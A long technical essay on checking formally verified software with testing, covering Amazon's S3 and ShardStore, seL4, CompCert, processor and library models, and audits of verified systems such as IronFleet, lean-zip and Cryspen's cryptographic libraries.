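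The team wrote the models in Rust rather than in a specification language, so engineers could update a model along with the code. They could also use it in place of the real component in other tests, which gave them a reason to keep it accurate. Using Rust makes proofs about the models harder, and in 2021 the team had only begun to experiment with them. According to AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale*, the tests run through hundreds of millions of scenarios before each deployment.

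### Crashes and simultaneous operations

ShardStore is allowed to lose data it had not finished writing when the power fails, so comparing it against a model that keeps every write would raise false alarms. ShardStore returns a token with each write, which a program can use to check whether the data is safely on disk. The tests insert crashes at random points and check two rules. If the token showed the data as safe before the crash, the data must be readable afterwards, unless a later write replaced it. After a normal shutdown, every token must show its data as safe. Without the second rule, a version of ShardStore that never showed any data as safe would pass.

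One of the bugs this exposed depended on an unlikely coincidence. ShardStore stores data in chunks. Each chunk begins with a two-byte marker and a random identifier, and ends with the same identifier, so that the cleanup task can recognise a damaged chunk. In the failing test, the end of one chunk's identifier spilled onto a new disk page, and a crash destroyed that page. ShardStore then wrote another chunk there, with its marker where the lost bytes had been. The marker happened to match those bytes, so the damaged chunk looked complete. The cleanup task therefore skipped the start of the new chunk and discarded that chunk, although ShardStore had already reported it as safe.

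If two bytes are lost, a random identifier has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the marker. The tests still found this case, and the developer fixed it before requesting a code review.

Simultaneous operations need another technique, since the result can depend on the order in which threads run. Two threads of only 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and ShardStore's larger tests have over a million steps. The team used the tool Loom to check every interleaving of small, critical pieces of code, and wrote another tool, Shuttle, to randomly sample interleavings of larger tests.

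Loom found a race between two maintenance tasks. One task wrote a new chunk, but before it recorded the chunk's location, the cleanup task ran, found no record of the chunk and deleted it. The first task then recorded the location of data that no longer existed. Each task works correctly alone, so tests that run one operation at a time could not have revealed the bug.

### What the ShardStore tests caught and missed

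By 2021 the checks had stopped 16 issues from reaching production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving simultaneous operations. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models. A random test with 61 operations and nine crashes exposed one of these two mistakes, and the tool reduced that test to six operations and one crash.

Bornholt and colleagues also report a bug that the tests should have found but initially missed. An engineer had added a cache, which keeps recently used data in memory, and it was so large in every test that the code for fetching missing data from disk hardly ever ran. A human reviewer noticed a bug in that code, and the tests found it too once the team made the cache smaller. The cache size was an input to the tests, just as the operations were, but the team had not set up the generator to vary it.

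Some situations had no check. The team had found no good automatic way to test crashes during simultaneous operations. They also did not use random tests for a full disk, because the tests could not distinguish a space leak from normal overhead. A storage system always uses somewhat more space than its data needs, and the model could not predict how much. In 2021 the team knew of no missed bug that had reached production, though they could not rule one out.

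### Modelling the whole S3 interface

*High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)* (Jaber, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the behavior of S3 that customers see. S3 offers 96 operations and handles over 200 million requests a second. `GetObject`, which reads an object, accepts 21 parameters, and its result also depends on how the customer has set up the storage.

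Amazon has rewritten parts of S3 several times, but Jaber and colleagues decided against using an old version as the oracle, the role AuthV1 played, because two correct versions can give different answers. For example, if a request has both a malformed part number and the name of a bucket (a container for objects) that doesn't exist, a correct version may report either error. Their model therefore returns the set of acceptable errors. The tool learns which one a given version reports and raises an alarm if this later changes, because customers may have written code that relies on the original error. When the model can't predict a value, such as an identifier that S3 generates, the tool takes it from S3's response and uses it in later steps.

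To choose the tests, the team divides the possible values of each parameter into categories that should lead to the same behaviour. In a simplified `GetObject`, a bucket name can be invalid, valid but unused, or in use. The key, which is the object's name, has the same three possibilities if the bucket exists and only the first two if it doesn't. An optional checksum setting can be absent, valid or invalid. That gives

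*3 × (2 + 2 + 3) = 21 scenarios*

For each scenario, the tool first creates whatever buckets and objects it needs, and then sends one request.

The real `GetObject` has about 10^25 scenarios. To reduce this number, the team assumes that S3 stops at the first error and ignores the rest of the request. Requests with no error or one error then cover every path through the code, and requests with two errors show which error takes priority. Adding a third error should reveal nothing new. But there are still about 10^12 error-free scenarios, and testing them all would take well over 700 years at the tool's speed of roughly 150,000 requests an hour. Developers therefore choose groups of related parameters to test together before a release, while longer tests run in the background to find unexpected interactions.

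| Code under test | Issues stopped | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | 109 | 24 |
| S3 Express One Zone, a faster version launched in 2023 | 171 | 12 |
| Rewrite of the software that receives S3's requests | 92 | 10 |

The rewrite's other automated tests had missed all 92 issues. These are strong results for a service that was already 20 years old and had extensive tests.

The team also compared its method with random generation. Of 28,457 random requests, only 9,040 reached a new scenario. To cover a set of eight scenarios, the random generator needed 3,200 requests on average, while the systematic method needed eight.

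This comparison somewhat favours the systematic method, because it counts scenarios rather than bugs. Repeating a scenario with a new value is wasteful only if the software handles all values in a category the same way. For example, Jaber and colleagues treat all future dates in one parameter as equivalent. If a version of S3 stored times as signed 32-bit numbers, it would mishandle dates after January 2038, and a single test with next week's date would miss the bug. The tool does pick fresh values from each category, so repeated runs would give it more chances to find the bug.

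The models also cover only one operation at a time. Amazon checks simultaneous operations in S3 by other means.

### Checking designs and production logs

Some bugs are in a system's design rather than its code. In 2020 S3 began to guarantee that a customer who stores an object can immediately read the new version, which required difficult changes to how its computers coordinate. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that the team described the new design in P, a language for modelling systems as communicating state machines, then used a tool to explore the orders in which messages could arrive. This exposed several design mistakes early in development. P's *Case Studies* lists other uses, including a protocol for updating small internet-connected devices, where modelling revealed three bugs.

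This exploration can miss bugs for the same reasons that random tests of code do. In *Feedback-guided Adaptive Testing of Distributed Systems Designs*, Li, Desai and Padhye steered the exploration towards new behaviour, as a greybox fuzzer does, and report significant improvements across 94 models.

Even if a design is correct, the code may not follow it. In 2023 Amazon built PObserve, which checks the logs of a running service against the P specification. According to P's documentation, a parser turns the log entries into events, and the tool sorts these by time and passes each one to the specification's rules that apply to it. A rule might require that no read returns an older version of an object after a write has finished. Because PObserve uses existing logs, engineers don't have to add code to the service. But it can't detect a violation that left no trace in the logs, and it may sort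 events in the wrong order if two computers' clocks disagree.

Other companies have had mixed results with checking recorded behaviour against a model. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe one such effort in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*. They checked the software behind a Microsoft cloud service that keeps a tamper-proof record of transactions. They adapted an existing specification to their own protocol, linked it to 63,000 lines of C++ and added the check to the routine tests for each change. Their work on the model and the recorded behaviour together uncovered six subtle bugs before they could affect production.

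MongoDB, a database company, gave up on a similar attempt. Its engineers recorded what the database server did under random tests and checked whether the model allowed it. *Two attempts to compare a TLA+ spec with a C++ implementation* reports that the project came to require more effort than it was worth. MongoDB says its engineers had already written and checked several models, but a model written to examine a design may leave out the details that appear in a log, and then someone has to reconcile the two.

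Amazon combines these checks with several others. Brooker and Desai describe simulators that control the timing of every message, and tests that deliberately inject faults. They cite a 2014 study in which 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures in a group of distributed systems began when a non-fatal error was mishandled. They recommend comparing a system's behaviour under injected faults with a formal specification, because that catches far more than reading through the logs by hand.

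Comparing answers can't reveal every kind of failure, though. If an overloaded service responds too slowly, its clients may give up and resend their requests, which adds to the load. The service can then stay overloaded after the original cause has gone, even if every answer it gives is correct. Amazon studies such failures by simulating whole systems.

Brooker and Desai consider proofs worth the effort for critical security boundaries, such as authorization and the separation of virtual machines. Amazon's Firecracker software runs customers' virtual machines, and its developers have proved key properties of the code that connects a virtual machine to devices such as disks. Those properties should hold whatever the software inside the virtual machine does.

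## seL4 and CompCert: what a proof of the code covers and what testing adds

A proof about an authorization engine is of little use if the operating system it runs on or the compiler that built it is faulty. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug there can break every protection that other software provides. A compiler bug can make a correct program misbehave. seL4 is a kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. People have tested and used both for many years and have recorded what went wrong despite the proofs.

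### A small kernel and three descriptions of it

seL4 is a microkernel. It does only the work that needs full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves the rest, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. A program can use something only if it holds a capability for it, which is a permission that the kernel keeps track of and the program can't forge. The version that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved correct had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

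They described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows the difference:

| Description | Lines | What the scheduler does |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | Picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | Searches the queues from the highest priority down; threads of equal priority take turns |
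| C code | 8,700 | Makes the same search using arrays and linked lists |

The executable specification began as a 5,700-line prototype in the programming language Haskell. The team ran it on simulated hardware, with part of an existing operating system on top, to try out the design before proving anything. A tool then translated the prototype into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The team wrote the kernel's C code by hand, because the supporting software that a Haskell program needs is much bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to prove correct.

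### How the proof connects the C to the specification

With an executable specification and a C program, the team could have run both on random sequences of calls, as Amazon did with ShardStore. They proved that the C refines the specification instead. Let *s* be a state of the C kernel and *σ* a state of the specification, and let *R(σ, s)* mean that the two represent the same situation. The team had to show, for every operation:

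*If R(σ, s) holds and the C can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.*

If the two start in matching states, this property keeps them matching after any number of operations. The team proved it first between the abstract and executable specifications, then between the executable specification and the C code. Together, the proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

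When the C code picks a thread to run, for instance, the proof must show that the specification could have picked the same one. The kernel records whether a thread is ready to run both in the priority queues and with the thread itself. If the two records disagreed, the kernel might skip a thread that is ready, so the team had to prove that they stay consistent. Facts like this, which hold before and after every operation, are called invariants. The team proved over 150 of them, which took about 80 per cent of the work on the first proof.

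The seL4 proof allows programs running on the kernel to do anything to their own memory and make any call, so it covers both buggy and malicious programs without an input generator. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and every call finishes.

The executable specification is still useful after the proof because the abstract specification leaves a lot unspecified. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification in the table but never run any other thread. Only the proof against the executable specification rules out such a scheduler.

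### What the proof took and what it found

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could prove a similar kernel in 6 person-years.

Before the proof of the C code started in earnest, student projects and work on an x86 version had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most of the bugs were typos, misreadings of the executable specification, or places that nobody had updated after a change, though many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 255 to mean that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero.

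These figures don't show how well random testing would have done. The 16 came from ordinary use, and a random comparison of the C with the executable specification would probably have caught many of the typos and misreadings. The team found the deeper mistakes, such as missing checks on users' input, while proving that the two specifications agreed. The comparison would have missed any of these that were also in the C.

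The effort needed to keep a proof up to date depends on the change. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding a new kind of temporary capability for replying to messages changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke many invariants and took about a person-year of proof work.

### Machine code and security

In 2009 the team had to assume that the C compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how they removed that assumption by checking the compiler's output. An automatic tool uses a formal model of the Arm processor and SMT solvers to prove that the compiled kernel's machine code behaves as the C code does. The proof doesn't cover other programs that the same compiler translates, but it is enough for the kernel. By then, the proofs and specifications had grown to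 480,000 lines.

The 2014 work also proved that, in the specification, a program can't change data (integrity) or learn information (confidentiality) without permission, and these security properties carry over to the code. A sandbox for AI agents needs both. They hold only if whoever sets up the system assigns capabilities sensibly, since two programs with write access to each other's memory are not isolated. Confidentiality also applies only between groups of programs called domains, each with its own slots of processor time. According to Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 proofs, developers used to have to fix the schedule of these slots for the life of the system, but a change this year lets them load a new schedule while the system runs.

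Each proof covers a particular configuration, meaning a processor type and a choice of features. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* with the proofs Proofcraft finished in June and August 2026. A dash means these sources list no finished proof.

| Configuration | C refines specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
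|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time features | Yes, since June 2026 | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | – | – |

seL4's fast path is hand-optimised code for the most common messages between programs. On an ordinary x86 server, seL4 has far less than the full set of proofs, and with multicore support switched on, it is no longer in a verified configuration.

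### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. The kernel contains about 340 lines of Arm assembly code that nobody has proved, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling the hardware directly. About 1,200 lines that start the kernel are also outside the proof. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and the kernel has to manage its caches correctly. (A cache is a small, fast copy of recently used memory.)

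The proof also assumes that devices that read and write memory without going through the processor, as many network cards and disks do, won't overwrite the kernel. A faulty driver could cause one to do so. Some computers have hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the verified configurations don't account for it. Anyone relying on the proof must therefore leave out these devices or verify their drivers.

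The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. If two isolated programs share a cache, one can use it to send the other a message. For each bit, the sender either fills the cache with its own data or leaves it alone, and the receiver measures how long its own memory reads take. Neither program breaks any rule in the specification. Researchers have been working to bring timing into the proofs, but the kernel can't solve the problem on its own. Sison (2026) recounts that the x86 and Arm processors in an earlier study had no instruction to clear many of the parts that can carry such signals. Some of those parts couldn't be switched off either, so some channels couldn't be closed.

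### Bugs found since the proof

The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change. According to the seL4 website, they do this to cover unproved code, to check some of the proof's assumptions, such as those about caches, and to check whether the specification matches what they intended.

The seL4 website reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. This is the kind of record that Littlewood and Strigini found missing, though it comes from the kernel's developers and covers only about 10,000 lines. The developers have found small defects in every class of unproved code, including the assembly and start-up code.

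A functional correctness defect is a difference between the code and the specification, so the count of zero leaves out mistakes that both share. A bug in the 64-bit Arm version may have been one of those. According to the release notes (seL4, 2025), when a program managing a virtual machine changed one of the machine's timer registers, the kernel could later restore the old value. Ryan Barry found the bug while working on the integrity proof, and Alison Felizzi found it independently. Proofcraft had completed the functional correctness proof for that version before the integrity proof, so presumably the specification allowed the same behaviour, or the mistake was in something the proof assumed.

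In July, seL4 (2026) fixed two security bugs that affected verified configurations. The more serious one let a program crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm. The program had to map a page of memory, map a page table, unmap that table, and then ask the kernel to clean the cache for the page. The kernel didn't check that the page was still mapped, so the processor raised a fault while running kernel code. Every earlier version had the bug. The bug does not contradict the proof that the kernel never crashes, because that proof assumes cache operations work.

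In the other, the kernel did not properly save and restore one register when switching between threads in the mode used for virtual machines, so one thread could overwrite another's value. The proof also assumes that thread switching works correctly.

Testing could have found the crash, which takes only four calls in the right order. A generator that ran random sequences of memory operations on a real Arm board might well have produced them. A test could find the register bug only if two virtual machines used the same register and a switch happened at exactly the wrong moment.

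The same release fixed a much worse bug in an unverified x86 configuration. A malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run arbitrary code with the kernel's full privileges. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. On its news page, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues and says that the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel that have no guarantees.

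### CompCert and what its proof promises

The seL4 team checks one compiled program at a time. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria, comes with a proof about the compiler itself, which therefore applies to every program it compiles. In simplified form, the theorem is:

*If CompCert translates a program S into T, and S has no undefined behaviour, then everything T can be observed to do is something S is allowed to do.*

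Undefined behaviour means operations that have no defined meaning in C, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem does not cover programs that perform such operations, or programs that CompCert refuses to compile.

In 2011, CompCert's proof did not cover every step from C text to a running program. Part of the first stage, which turns the text into a simpler internal language, was unproved. The proof ended at assembly code, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into machine code. It also relies on a formal model of what each processor instruction does.

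### Six CPU-years of random C programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built Csmith, which generates random C programs by choosing among the constructs the language allows at each point. The programs must avoid undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, because it can make two correct compilers produce different results, and the difference would not be evidence of a bug. Csmith therefore puts a check around risky arithmetic, so that a division by zero returns an ordinary number, and tracks where each pointer may point, so that the program never follows an invalid one.

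Each generated program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one checksum differed from the rest, they suspected the compiler that had produced that version. They never saw a majority of the compilers agree on a wrong answer, a better result than Knight and Leveson's experiment with students might have suggested. One likely reason is that a checksum can take many more values than a gate's decision, so wrong answers are less likely to match.

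"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also produced wrong code at first, because of errors in its unproved first stage. In response, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of that stage, including C's rules for converting between number types. In two other cases, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, although the instruction can only hold numbers up to 32,768. The formal model of the processor left out that limit, so the proof did not rule out the invalid instruction. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program ran.

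By early 2011, Csmith no longer found any wrong code from CompCert's development version after about six CPU-years of testing. The seL4 website quotes the finding that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent". CompCert's proof covers the middle end, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. The clean result is good evidence of CompCert's reliability because the same generator had found wrong code in every other compiler tested.

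*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists places where mistakes could still make CompCert produce wrong code, including the models of C and of the processor, and the way the proved compiler calls unproved algorithms. Unproved compilers still make mistakes. For example, seL4's July release fixes a case on RISC-V where GCC 14.2 miscompiled the call a program uses to give up its turn on the processor.

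### Testing models of the processor

A proof needs no input generator, but it relies on formal models of everything the code uses, such as the processor and the standard library. Any of these models can be wrong, as the PowerPC model was. Differential testing can find such errors, because a tester can run the actual chip or library and compare its behavior with the model's.

To test a model of a processor, a tester puts the chip and the model in the same state, executes one instruction on each and compares the results. Fox and Myreen did this with Arm development boards for the Arm model used in seL4's machine-code proof, as described in *A Trustworthy Monadic Formalization of the ARMv7 Instruction Set Architecture* (2010). Dasgupta, Park and colleagues ran more than 7,000 tests of single instructions for *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture* (2019),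 and found mistakes in both the processor's reference manual and earlier models.

Mistakes in the manual matter because people write models from manuals. SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library, uses special instructions that process several numbers at once. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* says that some of these instructions can be modeled in Rust and the models tested against the hardware's reference documentation. That should catch careless copying, but if the documentation is wrong, a faithful model will be wrong too, and only a test on the chip would reveal the error.

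Testing a processor model also depends on an input generator, but it is much easier than testing a kernel because each instruction does something simple and its boundary values are easy to list. Improving the model makes every proof that relies on it more trustworthy.

A recent proof about x86 shows how much such a model may have to cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about every run of a complete Linux program, from the moment the system starts it until it exits. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs of compiled libraries were for RISC-V and used a small version of the C library. Most Linux programs use a larger one, glibc, which runs a lot of code before the program's own code begins, including a routine that compares strings. On the processor that Leip's team modelled, this routine has 316 instructions, compared with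 14 in the small library on RISC-V.

glibc chooses that routine according to the processor it finds. The proof assumes the processor of the team's own test machine, so on a different one the program might run a routine that the proof never considered. The proof also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, but once the program's main function begins, every run must end as specified.

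### Testing models of a library

Almost every Rust program uses Rust's core library, so a proof about the program must account for what that library does. The library's code is highly optimised and closely tied to the compiler, which makes it hard to translate for a proof checker. Verification tools therefore usually replace it with a simpler handwritten model and assume the model is accurate. The developers of hax, a tool that translates Rust for several proof checkers, used to write a separate model for each one. According to the hax blog, these models were hard to get right in every corner case, even for ordinary arithmetic on numbers of limited size.

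They now write the models in Rust and translate them. Because both versions are ordinary Rust, a test can run the real function and its model on the same random value *x*:

*convert(real(x)) = model(convert(x))*

Here *convert* turns a value of the real library's type into the model's version of it. The developers require a property test for every model. The tests must run every line, apart from a few exceptions that the developers have to justify.

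Once a week, they also plant small bugs in the models to see whether the tests detect them. This showed that their tests of `min` and `max` were too weak. When two values count as equal, it can still matter which one the function returns. For example, a program that ranks files by size might have two different files of 5 kilobytes. If a test uses only plain numbers, equal values look identical, so a model that returned the wrong one would pass.

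Translating a correct Rust model into Lean can introduce errors, so the developers also translate a set of fixed examples, each with the answer the real library gives, and check that the Lean version returns the same answer. They don't yet measure how much of the code these examples cover. They say the process is too new to judge how well it prevents unsound proofs. So far, the models cover about 20 per cent of the items in 35 of the library's 55 modules.

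### Testing a specification taken from a standard

For SymCrypt, Microsoft starts by translating each public standard into Lean as literally as it can, so that a cryptographer can check the translation against the standard line by line. For example, one step in ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers, uses three nested loops to transform a list of 256 numbers, and the Lean version has the same three loops. The translation is also executable, so the team runs it on official test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs.

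Engineers write the production code in Rust, with all the usual optimisations. The Aeneas tool translates it into Lean, and the team, with help from AI agents, proves that the code gives the same result as the specification on every valid input. The proofs for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, a hash function, are complete, and preview versions of Windows already use the code.

Test vectors are few compared with Cedar's 10^8 nightly comparisons, but they can still be effective in cryptography. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that one wrong constant in the main calculation would change almost every output, and a single vector would reveal it. Vectors are much weaker for code that rarely runs. ML-KEM has a separate procedure for tampered messages. Valid messages never reach it, so a mistake in its specification would show up only if one of the vectors contained a tampered message.

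## Audits of software described as formally verified

Most of the mistakes people found in seL4 and CompCert after their verification were in code or models that the proofs assumed were correct. seL4's developers publish a list of those assumptions, but some other projects call their software verified and say much less about what the proofs leave out. An auditor of such software has to find the verification boundary, the line between code covered by machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them.

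### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes. IronFleet and Verdi each keep several computers in the same state. Chapar stores data on several computers and is meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect before its cause. The researchers read the code and ran the systems under a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail.

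They found 16 bugs:

| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to act on a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, the unproved code between the proved code and the network or disk | 11 | A client could slip extra commands into a request |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that keep the computers consistent, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking there. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The unverified systems were larger and had many more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs in the proved code is still impressive. Fonseca and colleagues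 attribute it to redundancy. A bug in proved code survives only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier also hides it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug.

Comparing Verdi's proved core with a simple model would have found none of the shim bugs. Running the whole server in the comparison could have found most of them, if the test generator had produced the right conditions. One bug let in extra commands because Verdi separated commands with line breaks but did not escape line breaks in clients' data. A generator limited to letters and digits would never have exposed it. The server also replaced its saved snapshot once every 1,000 events, and another bug lost data if the server crashed during the replacement.

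Three more bugs appeared when one computer had to catch up after falling behind. Triggering them took about 200, 2,500 and 500,000 missed requests, so a random test of a few dozen operations would not have found any of them. The last was in code generated from a proved function. The function's logic was right, but the code ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

Bugs in the verification tools need a different check. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at a line reporting no errors, so it missed the next line, which showed that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, it would pass any program, even one with a false assertion. The IronFleet download triggered this bug because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. Comparing IronFleet with a model would have revealed the problem only if IronFleet itself was wrong. Giving the verifier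 a program with a false assertion and checking that it reports an error does reveal the problem, and Fonseca and colleagues included such checks in a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Random testing has exposed many more bugs in verification tools. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports 50 in Frama-C, which analyses C programs, and describes similar work on Dafny's verifier and compiler.

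The developers confirmed every problem the researchers reported. However, IronFleet's developers did not consider the missing rule about repeated requests a bug, because they had a different understanding of the guarantee they had promised. They added a comment to the code explaining what the specification leaves out.

### A compression library written by AI agents

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems concerns any data *D* smaller than a gigabyte:

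*decompress(compress(D)) = D*

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, so the equation alone doesn't show that lean-zip follows the zlib format. Other proofs cover more of the compression code.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the lean-zip library in April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up if it knew the code had proofs, and then asked Claude to find bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover.

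One bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the size against the archive's actual length. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program. Nobody had proved anything about this code, although the tester described all the code remaining in the set-up as verified.

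The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests *24 + n* bytes of memory. Sums on a 64-bit computer wrap around to zero at 2^64. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, then tries to read an enormous number of bytes into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug.

The ordinary `unzip` program rejects false sizes, so comparing it with lean-zip would have exposed the crash on almost any archive with an absurdly large stated size. A generator that compressed random files would never have produced such an archive. The overflow happens only for the 24 largest values of *n*, so finding it requires testing boundary values rather than random ones. Writing a few bytes past the end of a buffer often does no visible harm, so the two programs' outputs might agree even at those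 values, which made the memory-error detectors essential.

The fuzzers could not check whether the decompressed contents were correct, so the clean result is only weak evidence that lean-zip's output is right, which is what the proofs are meant to establish.

*Keel* (2026) describes fuzzing that did check the program's answers. The developers of Keel, a formally verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel, ran it beside an unverified checker on about 64 million altered certificates. They read every case in which the unverified checker accepted a step that Keel rejected. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the fuzzing exposed several bugs in the unverified checker. The developers note that fuzzing can't add to a proof but does test the proof's assumptions, such as that the behavior of compiled C matches their formal model of C.

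### Thirteen bugs in two cryptographic libraries

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen (called CE Labs in later texts). The messaging app Signal uses both. The paper describes thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs.

The table lists the nine, with the inputs that would have exposed each one if the software had been compared with an independent version. ML-KEM is the key-agreement method that Microsoft's SymCrypt also implements, and ML-DSA is the corresponding standard for digital signatures.

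| Bug in unverified code | Inputs that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Wrong SHA-3 hashes on Arm processors without special SHA-3 instructions | Almost any, but only on such a processor |
| Versions for different processors disagreed about the order of bytes | Data written by one version and read by the other |
| Key generation for Ed25519 signatures discarded 5 bits of randomness | 31 in 32 random seeds, if both programs get the same seed |
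| Decryption crashed instead of returning an error | Any message that someone has tampered with |
| No check for a shared secret consisting only of zeros | A few special public keys |
| A message counter restarted, which reused values that must be unique | More than 4.3 billion messages in one session |
| ECDSA signatures had a second valid form | An altered signature, if the model forbids the second form |
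| The ML-DSA size limit was about twice the correct one | A signature from a signer that skips its own size check |
| The ML-DSA decoder checked the previous count instead of the current one | An encoding built to exceed the limit in its last row |

Random comparison would quickly have found the first four, given the right processors and some damaged messages. The byte-order bug caused decryption failures for Signal's users. Finding the other five requires a tester who thinks like an attacker or knows the standard well. For example, an honest ML-DSA signer never produces a signature above the correct limit, and random damage to a signature makes any verifier reject it for other reasons.

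*Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web* (2026) compares libcrux's ML-KEM code with that of four other libraries. All five gave matching results in about 181 million calls. This is good evidence for the operations compared, but the comparison did not cover signatures or the message counter. One of the project's two findings, a missing check in Google's BoringSSL library, came from reading several libraries' code against the same clause of the standard.

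### A specification with the wrong constant

The four bugs in the specifications and proofs did not change what the running program computed. One of them concerns how ML-KEM shortens numbers before sending them. The sender turns a number between 0 and 3,328 into one of *d* bits, where *d* is 1, 4, 5, 10 or 11, and the receiver expands it again. The standard defines the expansion of *y* as

*3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number*

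Integer division drops the remainder, so programmers round by adding half the divisor before they divide. The divisor here is *2^d*, so Cryspen's specification should have added *2^(d−1)*. It added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, the divisor in the compression formula just above it in the same file. For *d = 4* and *y = 1*, the specification gave 312 instead of 208.

The Rust code used the right constant, but the definition in the specification was wrong. The two give different answers, so nobody could have finished the proofs that the code matches the specification. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, argues instead that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The mistake lasted about 18 months because the build system accepted the module that connects the code to the specification without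 checking its proofs.

Cryspen's specification would have been easy to test exhaustively, because the five values of *d* allow only 2 + 16 + 32 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,122 inputs. The test would have failed immediately, since the specification is wrong on every input for the first four values and on 640 of the 2,048 inputs for *d = 11*, or 1,714 in all. Symbolic Software says that the specification is wrong on every input, but it is correct on the other 1,408. *Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web* tested two other libraries on all 3,122 inputs against an exact reference and found no differences.

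The other three mistakes were just as exposed:

- The specification of ML-KEM encryption left out a step that converts numbers back from another representation, so it gave the wrong ciphertext for virtually every message.
- A proof relied on the statement that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, always fit in one bit. Any test with a number above 1 refutes this.
- A specification for processor instructions, which the ML-DSA proofs use, multiplied *x* by itself instead of by *y*. It is wrong for any two different numbers unless *x* is zero.

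Almost any random test would have exposed the mistakes in the specifications, the most mathematical part of the project, while several bugs in the ordinary code appear only on inputs that an attacker would build. Apparently nobody had compared the specifications with working code. Microsoft runs its own ML-KEM specification on official test vectors, which would have caught both errors in the project's ML-KEM specification.

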